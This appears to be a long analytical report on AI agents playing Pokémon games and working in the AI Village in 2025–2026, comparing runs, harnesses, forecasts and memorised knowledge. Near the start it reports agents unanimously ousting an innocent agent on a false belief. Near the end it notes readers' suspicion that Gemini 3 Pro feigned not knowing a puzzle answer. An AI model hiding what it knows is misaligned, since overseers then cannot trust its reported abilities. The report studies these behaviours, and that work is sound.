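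Agreement could also spread a false belief. In the March 2026 game with hidden saboteurs, DeepSeek-V3.2 became convinced on the second day that GPT-5 was one of them. It searched a script that GPT-5 had written and claimed to find the word "EGG" in the pattern of blank spaces. AI Village's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that all the other agents went along with this and voted GPT-5 out unanimously. GPT-5 apologised, although it had never been a saboteur. As with Opus 4.5's grey wall, DeepSeek found what it was looking for in something almost featureless. Here, though, the other agents could have checked the spaces and apparently saw no need to.

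Gemini 2.5 Pro was still running in the Village in 2026, and had gone from blaming bugs to blaming an intelligent adversary in its system. It wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" that claimed "irrefutable proof" of this adversary. On 22 June the organisers asked all the other agents to help it, and told them to stay true to what they thought was logical and real. The agents in the Village in 2025 had no such instruction when o3 told them about its list.

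At first Gemini interpreted successes as well as failures as evidence of the adversary. When a web search for a tool to change its firewall worked normally, Gemini concluded that the enemy was blocking particular keywords and that its query had been specific enough to get through.

The others suggested tests whose results Gemini couldn't explain away so easily. AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026) describes how GPT-5.4 loaded the supposedly blocked download page, and how Claude Opus 4.6 pointed out that firewalls normally refuse the connections this one had refused. Gemini then fetched a web page from the command line and did a trial run of installing a program, and both worked. It wrote that this "conclusively disproves my network blockade hypothesis" and formally withdrew its theory of an adversary.

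AI Village's *Saving Gemini* reports that the whole conversation took nine minutes. The correction was still in Gemini's memory a week later, which suggests that agents can quickly undo a reinforced error if they find a decisive test and record the result. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the same model that published the plea a year earlier, so its relapse isn't evidence that newer models have the same weakness. Gemini started accepting the Village's goals again, but it kept misclicking and attributing the results to bugs.

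## How results changed from 2025 to 2026

In February 2025, Anthropic announced that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had won three of the eight badges in Pokémon Red. No other language model was then known to have got far in the game. By June 2026, models from three companies had finished games in the series, and one model had done so using only screenshots. The table lists the main runs in order. The step counts are most useful for comparing runs by the same developer. "Est." marks hours estimated from a model's average pace.

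| Ended | Model | Game | Harness | Steps | Hours | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic's test) | Red | Claude's early harness | About 35,000 | 140 (est.) | Three badges |
| Spring 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (third public run) | Red | Same, with new memory files | Over 200,000 | Not given | Three badges |
| May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Text map and helpers, built during the run | 106,505 | 813 | Finished |
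| June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, newer version | Blue | Text map and helpers, complete from the start | 36,801 | 406.5 | Finished |
| By Aug 2025 | o3 | Red | GPT harness | 18,184 | Over 360 | Finished |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | GPT harness with minimap | 6,470 | About 170 | Finished |
| By Dec 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | GPT harness with minimap | 9,454 | 108 | Finished |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Game data, screenshots and tools the model writes | 24,178 | About 408, with downtime | Finished, including the hidden last boss |
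| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Claude's, with small changes | About 230,000 | At least 1,400 (est.) | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road |
| Early 2026 | Gemini | Blue | No text map or ready-made helpers | Not given | Not given | Finished |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Claude's | About 30,000 to Victory Road | Not given | Eight badges, stuck in Victory Road |
| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Claude's, with zoom and stored screenshots | No reliable count | Not given | Finished |
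| June 2026 (announced) | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots alone | Not published | About 50, unsourced | Finished |

### From steps to hours

Anthropic gave the length of its Claude 3.7 test in actions. Julian Bradshaw used the public stream to estimate the hours in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* Claude had taken about 12,000 actions in the first 48 hours of its third run, or about 250 an hour. At that rate, 35,000 actions would take about 140 hours, or three and a half 40-hour working weeks.

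Bradshaw compared this with the 26 hours an average person takes to finish the whole game, according to a website that collects players' times. A commenter was "extremely dubious" that the figure held for people in general. Bradshaw agreed that the site attracts keen players but knew of no more objective number.

Claude's pace does not reliably predict another model's. GPT-5 averaged fewer than 40 steps an hour, so its 6,470 steps took about a week. At Claude's pace of 250 steps an hour, they would have taken 26 hours, the same as the human time. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 131 steps an hour in its first run and 91 in its second.

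Claude 3.7 did worse in its second and third public runs than the 35,000-action figure suggests. The second run ended at the same count with only two badges, and the third needed over 200,000 actions to win three. Most rows of the table describe a single run, so part of any difference between them may be luck. When Karten and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play the opening of Pokémon Emerald several times in the same harness, it took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes to beat the first gym leader. Luck should even out somewhat over a whole game, but a single long loop can still take up most of a run.

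### The finished games of 2025

Gemini 2.5 Pro's first run through Blue lasted 813 hours, or about 34 days. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* says the second run began on 17 May 2025. It was restarted on 22 May and took 406.5 hours from then, which puts its finish around 8 June.

The second run took about a third as many actions and half the time. It used both a newer version of the model and the finished harness, so comparing the runs doesn't isolate the effect of either change.

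The run could have been even faster. Gemini's team was less overtrained than in the first run, and Gemini needed seven attempts to beat the five trainers at the end of the game. After some of the defeats, it spent many hours solving Victory Road again, although it could have flown straight back. In one attempt, the last opponent had one Pokémon left, and Gemini lost because it didn't revive its only strong one, though it had the items to do so. It also treated the item Full Heal as if it restored health. Full Heal only cures conditions such as poison, which Gemini could explain correctly when asked.

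OpenAI's models improved by a similar proportion on Red. TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time* reports that o3 took 18,184 steps and GPT-5 took 6,470, or 64% fewer. The time fell from over 15 days to about seven.

GPT-5.1 then finished Pokémon Crystal, a longer and more complex sequel, in 108 hours. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* estimates that this is about three times as long as a human player needs. Gemini's first run through Blue had taken about 31 times as long as Bradshaw's figure for a person, its second about 16 times, and GPT-5's run through Red six or seven times. During 2025, the time agents took to finish a game fell from a month to less than five days. Developers also improved their harnesses over the same months, so the gains weren't entirely due to better models.

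AI agents were still slower than people on short stretches of the game. When Karten and colleagues ran five leading models in the same harness, the fastest, Gemini 3 Flash, took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average to beat the first gym leader in Pokémon Emerald. Average human players took 1 hour 22 minutes, and the best speedrunner took 18 minutes.

### Gemini 3 Pro's conflicting times

Zhang had Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro race through Crystal on stream in late 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”* reports that Gemini 3 Pro finished in 17 days, or 408 hours. Karten and colleagues mention a "173-hour completion" by the same model but don't name the game.

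The figure of 17 days is almost certainly correct as elapsed time. Zhang wrote in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* that the race had started a little over two weeks earlier, whereas 173 hours is only about a week.

The shorter figure may leave out time when the model wasn't available. A reader in alphabetting's discussion *Gemini 3 Pro vs. 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal* quotes Zhang as saying that Gemini 3 Pro "was often overloaded, which produced long spans of downtime". Downtime would have to make up 58% of the race to bring 408 hours down to 173. That is a lot, but the resulting pace is believable. The turn count in Aigazine's *Gemini 3 Pro beats Pokémon Crystal in 24,178 turns* works out to 140 turns an hour over 173 hours, close to the 131 of Gemini's first run through Blue. The 173 hours could also belong to a different run, or to an earlier point in Crystal, which continues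 well beyond the fight that ends the main story.

Reports of Gemini 2.5 Pro's result also conflict. Quantum Zeitgeist reports that it had four of the 16 badges when Gemini 3 Pro finished, and projects that it would have needed 69 days and over 15 billion tokens to finish. Aigazine reports that it finished in 42,108 turns. If both figures were right, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have used about 356,000 tokens per turn, compared with about 78,000 for Gemini 3 Pro, which used 1.88 billion in total. The 42,108 turns therefore probably come from a different run or measure a different stretch of the game.

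The projection is also rough. The older model took 17 days to earn a quarter of the badges, and multiplying by four gives 68 days, about the same as the projected 69. Gemini 3 Pro was clearly much faster, but the claim that it was "eight times" as efficient is based on the ratio of the token counts, which depends on how the older model would have performed in the three quarters of the game it hadn't yet played.

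One reader in the thread estimated the cost at $22,560 by multiplying all 1.88 billion tokens by $12 per million, the price for text the model writes. Most of an agent's tokens come from rereading its prompt, and these cost less, so the real bill was probably well below that.

Gemini 3 Pro won every battle in the game, including a seven-hour fight against the hidden last boss, for which it devised a plan called "Operation Zombie Phoenix". The harness didn't supply opponents' health, so the model estimated it from the screen. In the eighth gym, the game data didn't show which boulders had fallen through holes in the floor, and the model got out of a loop by checking the screenshot. But it spent hours pressing left and right on a radio controlled with up and down, and it usually finished one task before starting another, even when it could have combined them.

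### Claude's year in Pokémon Red

Claude was still trying to finish Red while other companies' models moved on to Crystal. Opus 4.5 had taken 48,854 steps in over 300 hours when *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* appeared in December 2025. Two months later, *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* reported that it was in Victory Road with all eight badges, after about 230,000 steps. At its earlier pace, that many steps would take at least 1,400 hours, or about two months of continuous play.

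Opus 4.6 reached the same cave in about 30,000 steps. Opus 4.5 took at least 199,000, counting only its steps before Silph Co., inside it, in the Safari Zone and in the Cinnabar Mansion. By this measure, the newer model was more than six times as fast.

Almost all of the difference came from two buildings, Silph Co. and the mansion. Without them, Opus 4.5's total drops to about 37,000 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6 needed for the whole route. The two models may have been fairly similar for most of the game, with Opus 4.6 avoiding the two worst loops. That is still a real improvement, since much of the game depends on getting out of loops, but it is narrower than it looks from the totals.

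Opus 4.7 finished Red in May 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a blog post that scores its author's forecasts for the year, gives a total of about 112,000 steps. That figure is probably a mix-up, because Opus 4.5 spent the same number of steps in the mansion alone. It also fits poorly with viewers' impression that Opus 4.7 saved a huge number of steps by entering more button presses at a time.

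The following month Anthropic announced Fable 5's FireRed run with a 52-second time-lapse video. Planned Obsolescence puts the run at about 50 hours of play, without giving a source. Hu's independent test suggests this is plausible. According to *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Fable 5 played 2,000 turns in 6 hours 45 minutes, which cost $73.50. *The Brave Wanderer* estimates that those turns covered about 10% of FireRed's main story. At that rate, the whole story would take about 68 hours and cost about $735. Hu expected a full game to cost more, in the low thousands of dollars, and the hardest places do come later. But a model that avoided long loops could finish in about 50 hours.

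Models released since then have taken shorter tests, such as SpeedrunBench, which stops at the first badge.

### The same period in the AI Village

The Village had old and new models working on the same goals at the same time, which none of the Claude Pokémon runs did. In December 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was still there when Opus 4.5 joined. Opus 4.5 completed 15 chess matches and 18 museum exhibits, about twice Sonnet's 8 of each. Tekofsky attributes the difference to Opus 4.5's more reliable and effective actions. Sonnet was a respectable baseline because it had been the Village's dependable agent for months.

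A doubling in nine months is modest compared with the Pokémon record, where the same two models went from three badges to eight. The measures aren't equivalent, though, because a slow chess player holds back a fast opponent, and neither count measures quality.

The companies ranked differently in the Village than in Pokémon. Claude models led on nearly every Village goal in 2025. Opus 4 made about three times as much as its competitors in the shop contest, and Tekofsky names only two goals that another company's model clearly won, the debate (o3) and the chess tournament (DeepSeek). In Pokémon, however, Claude was the last of the three main competitors to finish a game. A viewer who followed only one of these projects would have got a wrong, or at least very partial, idea of which company had the most capable agents.

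Results that depended on people outside the Village didn't improve. The second charity campaign raised less than the first, and the second live event drew a smaller crowd. The declines are weak evidence about the models, because public interest had faded, but they show that an agent's results don't always improve in proportion to its speed.

### Jumps or small gains

Claude's progress through the story came in jumps. Four models in a row got no further than Claude 3.7. Opus 4.5 then won all eight badges but stopped in a cave. Opus 4.6 stopped in the same cave, and Opus 4.7 finished the game.

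People who watched the play saw more gradual improvement. *On getting unstuck* describes steady progress with no clear breakthrough, and viewers who followed Opus 4.7 considered it smarter than the two models before it, but not much smarter.

Both descriptions can be true, because a player has to get past every obstacle to finish. Suppose a game has ten hard obstacles, and a model has the same chance of getting past each one before its run ends. With a 70% chance at each obstacle, it finishes about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). At 90% it finishes 35% of the time, and at 97%, 74%. So small, regular gains in ability could produce a long series of failures followed by a sudden success. Real obstacles differ in difficulty, and one weakness can affect several of them, which would make the jumps sharper.

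Playing from raw screenshots is the skill most likely to have really jumped. In VideoGameBench, a test cited by Hu, models play from screenshots in real time. The best model completed 0.48% of each game on average, and none got beyond 0.9% of Pokémon Crystal. In the PokéAgent competition of late 2025, according to Karten and colleagues, no leading model made more than trivial progress without a sophisticated harness. About half a year later, Fable 5 finished FireRed without one.

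Nobody published a full attempt by Opus 4.5, 4.6 or 4.7 under Fable 5's conditions. The only results to compare are one near zero and one completed game, so even gradual improvement between them would look like a sudden jump.

### What people predicted

Forecasters expected Claude to win much sooner than it did. Shortly after the stream began, Metaculus' *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) showed a median estimate of 13 July 2025, with a 50% chance of a win between 12 June and 4 September and only a 4.9% chance that it would come after the end of the year. Claude won in May 2026, about fourteen months after the question opened on 11 March 2025. The median estimate had implied a wait of about four months.

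Only five people had contributed to that estimate. Later, when eight had, Metaculus showed a date after 31 December 2025, which was correct but was also the latest answer the question allowed. One forecaster had regularly told the others how the run was going and accepted part of the blame for the early optimism. The group did better on a new question for 2026. From February onwards, its members mostly expected a win in May or June.

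By contrast, a small play-money market, *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?*, underestimated Claude's rivals. It put the chance at 38% at one point, when Claude 3.7 was the only model known to have made much progress. o3 finished Red at least nine months before Claude. Gemini had finished even earlier, but on Blue, which the question didn't cover. The commenter who predicted in March 2025 that some model would finish Red within three months was right if Gemini's Blue run counts, and slightly too optimistic if it doesn't.

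Individual Claude models also did worse than expected. When Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025, it mentioned that the model had written itself a "Navigation Guide" while playing Pokémon. A commenter on *Gemini 2.5 Pro just beat Pokémon Blue* had assumed that Anthropic had trained the model on the game and that it would be "just about one-shotting" it, and had found it suspicious that the announcement left out how well the model played. Opus 4 got no further than its predecessor, which the commenter took as support for longer timelines to advanced AI.

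*Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* predicted that Opus 4.5 would win if it had unlimited time. The stream switched to Opus 4.6 about two weeks later, so the prediction was never tested. Opus 4.6 then spent months in the same cave, which makes the prediction look doubtful but doesn't refute it.

At least one forecast made in January 2026 was too cautious. The Planned Obsolescence post gave an 80% chance that, by the end of the year, an AI would play Pokémon or a similarly hard game as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no special training for the game and no more help than Claude's harness gave. In August its author judged that this had already happened. Opus 4.7's win can't be the basis for that judgement, because the model was stuck on one boulder for a day and a typical child would not be. The judgement depends on Fable 5, and so on the unsourced figure of 50 hours.

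The post adds that Claude may be more efficient than a child at learning the game. It assumes that a child's brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and that a leading model performs about 4 × 10¹¹ per token. A child who plays for 25 hours would then use 9 × 10¹⁹ operations. If Fable 5 needed 20,000 turns, and each added 1,071 tokens as in Hu's test, it would use about 9 × 10¹⁸, a tenth as many. If the estimate of the brain's speed were ten times lower, the difference would disappear. The comparison also leaves out what Claude had read about the game before it started, so Claude was not learning the game from scratch.

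The author's harder forecast for games was a 20% chance that an AI would match a top player with 50 hours of practice at Slay the Spire 2, a card game too new for models to have read much about. No AI had done this by August 2026. One project's agents won six of ten runs at the easiest difficulty, but none of 21 runs two levels higher. The forecasts about organising events fared worse than the one about Pokémon. The author had given an 80% chance that agents could arrange a child's birthday party for about 20 guests, and in August couldn't tell whether they were able to. Agents clearly still couldn't organise a wedding for 100. The Village's live show in June fits this assessment, since the agents relied on an experienced organiser for the practical arrangements.

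Tekofsky predicted that newer Village agents would show another leap in 2026 if the year was anything like 2025. Opus 5 fulfilled that prediction by disproving 481 conjectures, since no agent in 2025 had produced anything comparable. The prediction was less accurate for goals that depended on reaching people, and for the agents that produced tens of thousands of unread web pages.

In March 2025, Bradshaw allowed that human-level AI might arrive within two years, but thought "some new paradigm is yet required" for that to happen. The two years end in March 2027, so the prediction is still open. It looks too pessimistic as an explanation of why Claude was failing at Pokémon, because later Claude models finished the game and were still language models that wrote notes and pressed buttons in a loop.

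However, Bradshaw never said what would count as a new paradigm, and Anthropic hasn't published enough about how it trained those models to rule one out. Many people would expect a new paradigm to let agents learn permanently from their own experience, which agents still can't do.

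## What the results owe to model, harness and memorised knowledge

In April 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro was nearly twice as far through Pokémon as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had taken about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Logan Kilpatrick, who led product for Google's AI Studio, publicised Gemini's lead but mentioned that the two models had different harnesses. When a Reddit user asked why Gemini was so much more successful, Zhang answered, "Better framework, in my opinion." Bradshaw, who collected these figures in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, mostly agreed. One commenter called the post a straw man, arguing that nobody had claimed the streams were a rigorous test.

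That is fair to Zhang and Kilpatrick, but other people did use the streams to judge the models, and some adjusted their forecasts of AI progress as a result. A model may finish a game because it is more capable, but also because its harness handles more of the task, its training data included a walkthrough, or it was lucky.

### Unequal help

Claude and Gemini saw different graphics. *Gemini Plays Pokemon* mentions a fan-made patch that redraws Pokémon Blue in the style of its sequels. The patch probably made little difference to Gemini's progress, since Gemini played about as well without screenshots. According to *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building* (2025), this came to light only because the model was bad at reading pixel fonts. But the patch would matter to anyone who used the two streams to compare how well the models interpret images.

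Descriptions of harnesses can also mislead. Hu examined nine of the better-known open-source Pokémon harnesses before building his own. *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* reports that only one gave the model nothing but screenshots, and it had no memory and stopped after 100 turns. Some developers claimed that the model saw only the screen, but their harnesses also added coordinates from the game's memory to every prompt. One harness never sent the model the screenshot.

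Another difference is whether the game pauses while the model thinks. It does in the public streams, so a slow model loses nothing in the game. Hu writes that his FireRed trial ran in real time, which would be harder. However, his prompt included the line "The game only advances when you act", and the game's clock moved only about 19 minutes during a session of 6 hours 45 minutes, so the game was probably paused for most of the session.

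### Changes in mid-run

Zhang added tools to Gemini's harness throughout the first Blue run, so the total of 106,505 steps covers several harnesses. Nobody can tell how far Gemini would have got with the original one. The total may also be slightly too low. The stream's timer and step counter were off for roughly the first 48 hours. By April, Zhang had corrected only the timer, because nobody knew how many actions were missing. At the run's average pace, 48 hours would be about 6,300 actions, or 6% of the total.

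The second run avoided this problem, but Zhang's promise to restart it if Gemini became hopelessly stuck could have caused another. Restarting is sensible when developing software, but it means the run that finally counts is one that didn't get stuck, so readers can't judge the agent's reliability without also knowing how many runs the developer abandoned. Zhang restarted only to match the Claude 4 stream, but nobody outside Anthropic knows how many runs, if any, were abandoned before Fable 5's FireRed run.

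The Claude stream's harness usually changed along with the model, which kept each run consistent but makes the runs harder to compare.

### Luck

Small accidents can have large effects on a run. Gemini once failed in the Safari Zone because its bag was full and it couldn't pick up the item it needed. Claude's time in Mt. Moon varied greatly depending on which direction it happened to wander. Bradshaw estimated that a rigorous benchmark would need at least ten full playthroughs, which might take a year, and new models would be available to test by then.

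A rough calculation shows why one run per model is too few. Suppose luck typically (one standard deviation) multiplies or divides a model's finishing time by 1.65. This seems reasonable, since Claude Sonnet 4.5's slowest run to the first gym in Pokémon Emerald took more than three times as long as its fastest. Two runs by the same model would then differ by a factor of two or more about a third of the time. With ten runs each, the averages of two equally good models would differ that much only about once in 500 comparisons.

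Gemini's second run through Blue took half as long as its first, so on these assumptions luck alone could plausibly explain the difference. Luck should matter somewhat less over a whole game than on the way to one gym, but the shorter time is still weaker evidence of improvement than it appears.

### What counts as a step

Karten and colleagues point out that the projects' "steps", "actions" and "turns" have no shared definitions. Even within one harness, the number of button presses in each step depends on the model. The instructions in Hu's harness allowed up to five presses at a time. Fable 5 entered more than one in 85% of its calls and averaged 3.3 presses per call. Claude Opus 4.8 never entered more than three in earlier trials, and a small Qwen model running on Hu's own computer pressed a single button 60% of the time. A model that pressed one button per call would need about three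 times as many steps as Fable 5 to walk the same route.

A model that takes fewer steps can still be slower and more expensive to run, because it may think longer about each one. In the competition that Karten and colleagues organised, the agent that reached its goal in the fewest steps, 649, came fifth by time, while the winner took 1,608 steps.

*SpeedrunBench* avoids part of the problem by counting the frames the game has drawn, which don't depend on how a developer groups button presses. Frame counts also show differences that a pass-or-fail score would miss. Three models won the first badge in Pokémon Blue, but the slowest needed about three times as many frames as the fastest.

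### Changing the model or the harness alone

The clearest evidence comes from tests that change one thing at a time. Google ran different Gemini models in Zhang's harness, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the choice of model had a strong effect on performance, so the harness doesn't explain all of the results.

*Orak* (2025), a benchmark built from many video games, tested 12 models on Pokémon Red, three times each. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83.3 every time and DeepSeek-R1 scored 75. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 63.9 and GPT-4o 38.9, with a standard deviation of about nine points for each. The other eight models, most of them small, scored zero.

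The models received the state of the game as text, so their ability to interpret images can't explain these differences. Adding pictures left Gemini's score unchanged and raised GPT-4o's only to 41.7, well within its normal variation. The test limited the open models to 1,000 game steps, so it shows little about the long loops that decided the public runs.

*AutoHarness* (2026) instead kept the model fixed and changed the harness. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a program to check proposed moves, which was then used to filter the same model's moves in other games. With this filter, Flash beat the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro in 9 of 16 two-player games, winning 56.3% of matches to Pro's 38.2%. In single-player games, the program raised Flash's average score from 0.673 to 0.745. Pro scored 0.707, so adding the program improved on Flash's original score by about twice as much as switching to the larger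 model.

These weren't Pokémon games, and checking moves may help more in a game with strict rules than in navigating a Pokémon cave. Still, a small piece of software can evidently reverse the ranking of two models. Flash wrote that software, so some of the credit for the harness belongs to the model. The same is true of the later Gemini streams, in which the model wrote its own route finders.

### Gemini against Gemini

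Zhang's race through Pokémon Crystal was the best-designed comparison among the public streams. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro started the game at the same time in the same harness, so the older model was a proper baseline, which no Claude stream had.

The two harnesses didn't stay identical, because the models could write their own tools. Quantum Zeitgeist describes how Gemini 3 Pro was trying to rename a Pokémon but couldn't enter a long enough sequence of button presses, so it wrote a tool called "press_sequence". The tool would also lower its turn count. The race was still fair, since writing useful tools is part of what a capable agent does, but turn counts are a poor measure of how much reasoning each model needed.

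Each model ran only once, which is the comparison's biggest weakness. A reader in the thread started by alphabetting thought Gemini 3 Pro was the better model anyway, but objected that one run each was not strong evidence. If the projection is right and the older model would have needed four times as long, the rough assumptions above give about a 5% chance of a gap that large between two equally good models. The newer model was therefore probably better, but the race is little help in estimating how much better. Overloaded servers also affected Gemini 3 Pro more, so the elapsed time, if anything, understates its lead.

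Another reader asked whether Gemini 3 Pro had simply been trained on the many accounts of where Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled. Using the same harness for both models doesn't rule this out, because the newer model's training data also includes more recent text.

### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten and colleagues created the PokéAgent Challenge as a common test to fix these problems. It ran from July to December 2025 as a competition at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, and attracted more than 100 teams. It consisted of battles between agents and the race through the opening of Pokémon Emerald.

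Karten and colleagues describe every system along five dimensions to separate the model from the harness. State is the game information the model receives. Tools are the actions and programs it can use, and memory is what carries over between steps. Feedback covers how the agent learns whether its actions worked and whether anything reviews its decisions. Fine-tuning is any extra training on the task. None of the public streams used a model fine-tuned for Pokémon, but they differed in most other respects.

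The classification is useful but contains at least one mistake. The paper describes the public streams as loops of observing and acting, with no explicit mechanism for agents to evaluate their own decisions. But by spring 2025, Critic Claude and Guidance Gemini both existed for that purpose. Casual comparisons of these harnesses deserve even less trust, since specialists can misdescribe them too.

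The race has 15 milestones and ends when the player beats Roxanne, the first gym leader. Agents see the screen and receive the species, level, health and status of their Pokémon, but no data on items, moves, puzzles or moving obstacles. The game keeps running while the agent thinks. Ranking depends first on milestones reached, then on time.

Six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached every milestone. The table lists four of those six, along with two human times and two of the organisers' own tests.

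| Player | Method | Time to beat Roxanne |
|---|---|---|
| Best human speedrunner | Practice | 18 min |
| Heatz (winner) | Language model writes scripts, then neural networks learn from them | 40 min 13 s |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | Neural networks trained by trial and error | 1 h 14 min 43 s |
| Average human players | Ordinary play | 1 h 22 min 5 s |
| Anthonys | Language model with a specialised harness | 1 h 29 min 17 s |
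| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash with a specialised harness | 2 h 4 min 29 s |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Organisers' harness | About 2 h 24 min (average) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Organisers' harness | 6 h 25 min to 20 h 45 min |

Heatz had a language model divide the route into small goals, each with a test for whether the agent had reached it. The model then wrote a script for each goal and revised the scripts that failed. Neural networks learned to imitate the scripts, then improved on them by trial and error, finding shorter routes and avoiding unnecessary fights. These networks act much faster than a language model can, which is a large advantage when the clock keeps running. But the two fastest entries were trained through many attempts at this part of the game, so they show little about what a language model can do in a game it hasn't been trained to play.

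Without a harness, the leading models of late 2025 completed effectively 0% of the task. They wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue. The organisers also tried the coding harnesses Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, adding tools for reading the game's state, pressing buttons and finding routes. These agents lost track of where they were in the story and made false assumptions about what they had finished, even though the same models succeeded in the organisers' own harness. This is strong evidence that, to play for thousands of steps, an agent needs a good way to keep its plan and memories in order as well as tools.

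The results also show how much harnesses can differ. Deepest used the older Gemini 2.5 Flash and still beat the average time of Gemini 3 Flash in the organisers' harness. Deepest had a guidebook with advice for each milestone, such as which starter to choose against Roxanne. Anthonys went further, dividing the route into seven phases with separate instructions and using ordinary code to plan paths over a map taken from the game's memory. Much of this speed therefore came from people's knowledge of the game.

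The organisers' agent sometimes played worse when it could consult a Pokémon wiki, because it found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game. The organisers removed the wiki from their baseline tests.

### Battle scores and other benchmarks

The other half of the competition raises the question of whether Pokémon measures anything that ordinary tests miss. Models that score well on one AI benchmark usually score well on most others. In an existing table of 83 models and 49 benchmarks, two factors explained more than 90% of the variation, and scores on five benchmarks predicted the rest to within about seven points.

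Karten and colleagues added battle scores for the 16 models that appeared in both datasets. A model's score is its expected chance of beating a randomly chosen opponent. The same two factors explained only 27% of the variation in these scores. A rank correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The strongest correlation between the battle scores and any other benchmark was 0.77, and the average, ignoring sign, was 0.45.

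Battling seems moderately related to standard benchmarks, so the paper goes too far in calling it nearly "orthogonal" (almost unrelated) to them. With only 16 models, entirely unrelated rankings would produce correlations averaging about 0.2 in size by chance, so 0.45 suggests a real relationship. A correlation of 0.77 isn't weak either, although it is the highest of 49 and so probably partly due to luck.

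The battle scores also depend on a harness, which turns the state of the game into text and can search several moves ahead. On the competition's ladder, they also depended on speed, since agents short of time switched to simpler methods or ran out of time and lost. The organisers later added a separate leaderboard with a longer timer. The correlations cover only battles. Getting out of Mt. Moon requires different skills, and nobody has enough full playthroughs to calculate a similar correlation for them.

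### Memorised walkthroughs

A model trained on walkthroughs can skip much of the exploration a new player has to do. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) tested models' memorised knowledge with 200 questions on the official games Pokémon Red and Crystal and 200 on Brown and Prism, two fan-made games with far less written about them. GPT-5.6-sol correctly answered every question on the official games but 58 of the 200 on the fan-made ones. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored at least 92% on each official game and between 8% and 16% on the fan-made ones.

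The gap between the best and worst models also shrank, from 39.5 percentage points on the official games to 17 on the fan-made ones, where Opus 5, Flash-Lite and the small open model Gemma 4 31B were within two points of one another. Comparisons on Pokémon Red may therefore partly measure how well the models remember the game. The quiz tested only recall, though, and a model that knows every answer can still navigate the game badly.

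Hu's trials show this knowledge in use, though they are one person's work and mostly cover a single run per game. At turn 78 of FireRed, just after choosing its first Pokémon, Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the rival would pick Charmander and start a fight, and that it should then collect "Oak's Parcel" from a shop in Viridian City and take it back to Professor Oak. Fable 5 didn't receive the parcel until turn 219, and nothing on the screen had mentioned it.

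The game was in Chinese, yet Fable 5's notes and reasoning used the official English names, including "Viridian" 304 times. Later it recognised a minor opponent from his opening line about shorts and tried to remember which Pokémon he used. Hu had told it in the prompt not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games, but argues that a prompt can't switch such knowledge off, since a model also needs learned knowledge to recognise a dialogue box. Fable 5 did treat its memory as something to check, and recorded the rival's choice as fact only after seeing it on the screen.

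Zhang's Crystal race seems to show the opposite. Its prompt had a similar instruction, and Gemini 3 Pro struggled with a shutter puzzle. When Zhang asked about the puzzle in a separate chat, the model usually gave the correct solution. Zhang concluded that the instruction had suppressed what the model knew. Readers in alphabetting's thread suspected that the model was only acting as if it didn't know.

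A third possibility is that Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall the answer during play because its prompt was full of other things. A separate chat starts with a fresh context, like the one in which Gemini 2.5 Pro's pathfinder solved the Rocket Hideout maze. Rerunning the race without the instruction would help settle the question. One reader proposed changing the puzzle's solution in the game's code, which would show whether the model was reasoning or remembering.

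### A game without a walkthrough

Hu's most direct test of memorised knowledge used Pokémon Team Rocket Edition, the fan-made game from January 2026. Fable 5 made about a third as much progress in it as in FireRed, and *The Brave Wanderer* gives figures that help explain why. Fable 5 updated its notes 66 times, compared with 68 in FireRed, and only slightly more of its screenshots were repeats (11% against 8%), so it hadn't become careless or stopped moving. But it had 34 repeated conversations instead of 6, and the run cost $113.44 instead of $73.50.

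The game was somewhat familiar to Fable 5. Its starting base is a warehouse from the official FireRed, and the model remembered that the original had doors with passwords. Hu plans to rearrange the map of FireRed itself, keeping the graphics and rules the same, so that the model's memory of the route becomes misleading. This is meant to separate the effect of memorised knowledge from that of the new game's harder mazes.

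The threefold difference in progress is based on how long a person would take to cover the same ground. Hu puts the difference at tenfold when progress is measured as a share of each game, but that figure is misleading because the new game is much longer.

Hu wondered whether Anthropic had trained Fable 5 specifically on Pokémon, since the company has used the game as a showcase. He suggested giving several companies' models the same detailed quiz. If they all did well, their knowledge would more likely have come from public text. *GameBoyWorlds* has since found that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have extensive knowledge of the official games. This is evidence against special training by Anthropic alone, but it doesn't rule out that all three companies trained on Pokémon.

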